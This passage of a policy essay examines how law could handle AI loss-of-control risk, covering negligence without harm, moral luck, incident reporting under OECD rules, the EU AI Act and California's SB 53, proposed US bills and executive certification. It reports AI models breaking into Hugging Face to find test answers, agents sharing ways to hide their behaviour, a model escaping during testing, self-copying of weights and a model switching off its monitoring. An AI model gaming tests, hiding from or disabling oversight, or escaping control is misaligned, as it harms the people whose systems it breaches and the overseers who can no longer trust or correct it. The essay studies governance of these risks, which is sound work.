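Whether risk counts as a harm also affects who can sue. Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, describe and challenge the basic rule of negligence law that nobody can recover damages merely for exposure to a risk. Suppose a court abandoned the rule and valued a serious injury at $1 million. A company that raised the risk of that injury by one in a hundred million for each of 50 million people would owe each person one cent, or $500,000 in total. If the increase were one in a hundred thousand, it would owe each person $10, or $500 million in total.

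The company would then have to pay for the danger even if nobody could prove which injuries its model had caused. But the roughly 500 people who got hurt would receive $10 each, the same as everyone else. A fine or a compensation fund would probably serve them better.

### Luck

Cushman's experiments on outcomes suggest that people would blame Beth much more if she had killed Adam, yet she couldn't control whether he was an inch closer to the road. Most people accept that we should judge others only for what they can control, but in practice we also judge them for how things turn out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains. If two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and only one finds a child in the road, that driver is likely to get far more blame.

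One way to reduce the conflict is to separate how much someone is responsible for from how blameworthy they are. Both drivers were equally careless, but only the one who hit the child is responsible for an injury. Likewise, if the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had found their test answers on a hospital's server instead, the same mistakes by OpenAI's staff might have led to deaths. OpenAI would have had more to answer for, though its precautions would have been no worse.

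There are still practical reasons to consider outcomes. A crash is evidence that the driver was taking a serious risk, whereas an uneventful trip is weak evidence either way. Courts also cannot investigate every careless act. American law generally punishes murder more than attempted murder, but the Model Penal Code, an influential set of proposals for state criminal laws, recommends punishing at least some attempts as severely as the completed crimes.

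Drink-driving laws hold drivers accountable without waiting for someone to be hurt. Driving with too much alcohol in the blood is an offence whether or not the driver comes near anybody. Drivers know the limit in advance, and police can test for it at the roadside.

The risk that a model will escape control is hard to measure. On one common view, the probability of an event is how often it happens over many similar cases, but there is no long record of AI catastrophes to count. Adler (2003) argued in *Risk, Death and Harm* that creating a risk in this frequency-based sense should not be a tort or a crime if torts or crimes require harm. Legislators can require safety tests or reports without settling that debate, but they have to say what a company must report.

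### Which events companies must report

The OECD distinguishes incidents from hazards and counts an event as an incident only if it leads to harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar list of harms but sets a higher threshold. A "serious incident" must directly or indirectly lead to one of the following:

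- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply sets a five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it work) outside the company.

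Under California's Senate Bill 53, a model deceiving its developer is the only "critical safety incident" that requires no actual harm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that even this deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The other incidents, listed in an analysis by the California State Assembly, are loss of control that kills or injures someone, unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises.

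Summaries of the law can make it sound broader than it is. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists loss of control among the incidents that companies must report, without mentioning that someone must be injured. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, but only for dangers on the scale of 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

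The table applies the definitions to five possible events. Some of these readings are debatable.

| Event | OECD | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model disables a hospital's systems and patients die | Incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident |
| A model breaks into a company and exposes some data | Probably an incident | Only if the harm is serious enough | Only if it meets the deception test |
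| A model copies itself to an outside server and harms nobody | Hazard | Uncertain under the Act, though the code mentions such copying | Only if it meets the deception test |
| A model hides its behaviour from its developer and harms nobody | Hazard | Probably not | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Ministries gradually become unable to work without AI | At most a hazard | Probably not | No |

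Whether California law covers the Hugging Face break-in could depend on the law's wording. It exempts deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exemption might not apply, but the state would still need evidence that the models had deceived OpenAI. The agents on the German wiki shared ways to hide their behaviour, which comes closer to deception. OpenAI could argue that cheating on tasks did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

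California's law also covers some dangers before an incident happens. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The organisation says governments need to hear of critical incidents so they can intervene before these become catastrophes. Members of the public can report incidents too, according to a copy of the bill hosted by the law firm Sidley.

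However, the public will not see most of this information, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports and internal risk assessments from the state's public records law. Companies may be more candid if their reports stay confidential, and a detailed account of a security failure could help attackers. But if only officials can read a report, it cannot prompt anyone else to demand an explanation. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the combined, anonymised information. The summary might show whether incidents are becoming more common, but people will not be able to learn from it which company to ask about them.

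Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models before anyone was hurt. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement would not necessarily prevent an escape like the one in July, which happened during testing and involved an unreleased model.

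The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice such an escape early. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face could then have a claim without showing that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into its servers. But this liability would apply only after a model had acted against someone, so it would do little about a danger that has not yet materialised. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

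The public seems willing to support precaution before anyone is hurt. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation than if it did the reverse.

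The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. It was not statistically significant in China. The survey had no question about loss of control, and participants gave up nothing by choosing a proposal. Still, the results suggest that legislators can win support for safety rules without a grieving family, though they may need one to make people care enough to keep pressing for the rules.

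### Giving the danger a face

Campaigners can also try to make a diffuse danger look more like a familiar wrong by telling a story about a victim or naming someone responsible. Argument alone may not be enough. When Small and colleagues explained to donors the bias towards identified victims, the donors gave no more to statistical victims.

Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver with previous convictions killed her 13-year-old daughter, Cari. Over the next few years, many American states passed stricter drunk driving laws, and Congress pushed them to raise the drinking age to 21. Annual deaths in crashes involving drunk drivers roughly halved between 1982 and 2011, although safer cars and other changes also helped.

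Cari's story fairly represented a danger that was already killing about 20,000 Americans a year. Stricter enforcement against drunk drivers might have saved her and many people nobody had heard of. Campaigners against loss of control over AI have no such victim yet. They can describe a near miss or an imagined future, but it is harder to tell whether an imagined case represents the danger fairly.

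In May 2023, US Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton told a London conference that a simulated drone had killed its operator for getting in the way of its mission. News outlets around the world repeated the story. The Air Force denied running such a simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. People who remember the correction may have been slower to believe reports of real escapes in 2026. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a campaign that depends on trust has good reason not to risk spreading a false story.

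A true story can also direct attention to the wrong failure. The Dutch television report about Bulgarian benefit fraud helped bring about the policy that ruined innocent families. With AI, a recording of a chatbot threatening its user would probably get more attention than a log showing that a model had quietly switched off its monitoring. If the company then trained the chatbot to sound polite, the public might think it had solved the more serious problem too.

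Naming a culprit can lead to scapegoating. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator behind the wheel, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Her inattention was a real failure, but Uber could have foreseen it in someone whose job was to watch a car drive itself. Stories about users carry a similar danger, because blame can shift from the machine to the person who trusted it.

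Legislators can make a named person answerable even when there is no victim or story. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to personally certify their companies' financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A similar law for AI could require a named executive to certify which safety tests the company has run, what the results were and which warnings it has not resolved.

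The executive would answer for the truth of the statement, which she could check, and not for everything the model later did. This would make scapegoating less likely, as long as the company could not have a junior employee sign instead. After an escape, investigators would also have a record of what the company had believed beforehand, and such beliefs strongly affect how people judge an act. But the signature would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because every company involved could truthfully certify that its systems were working as intended.
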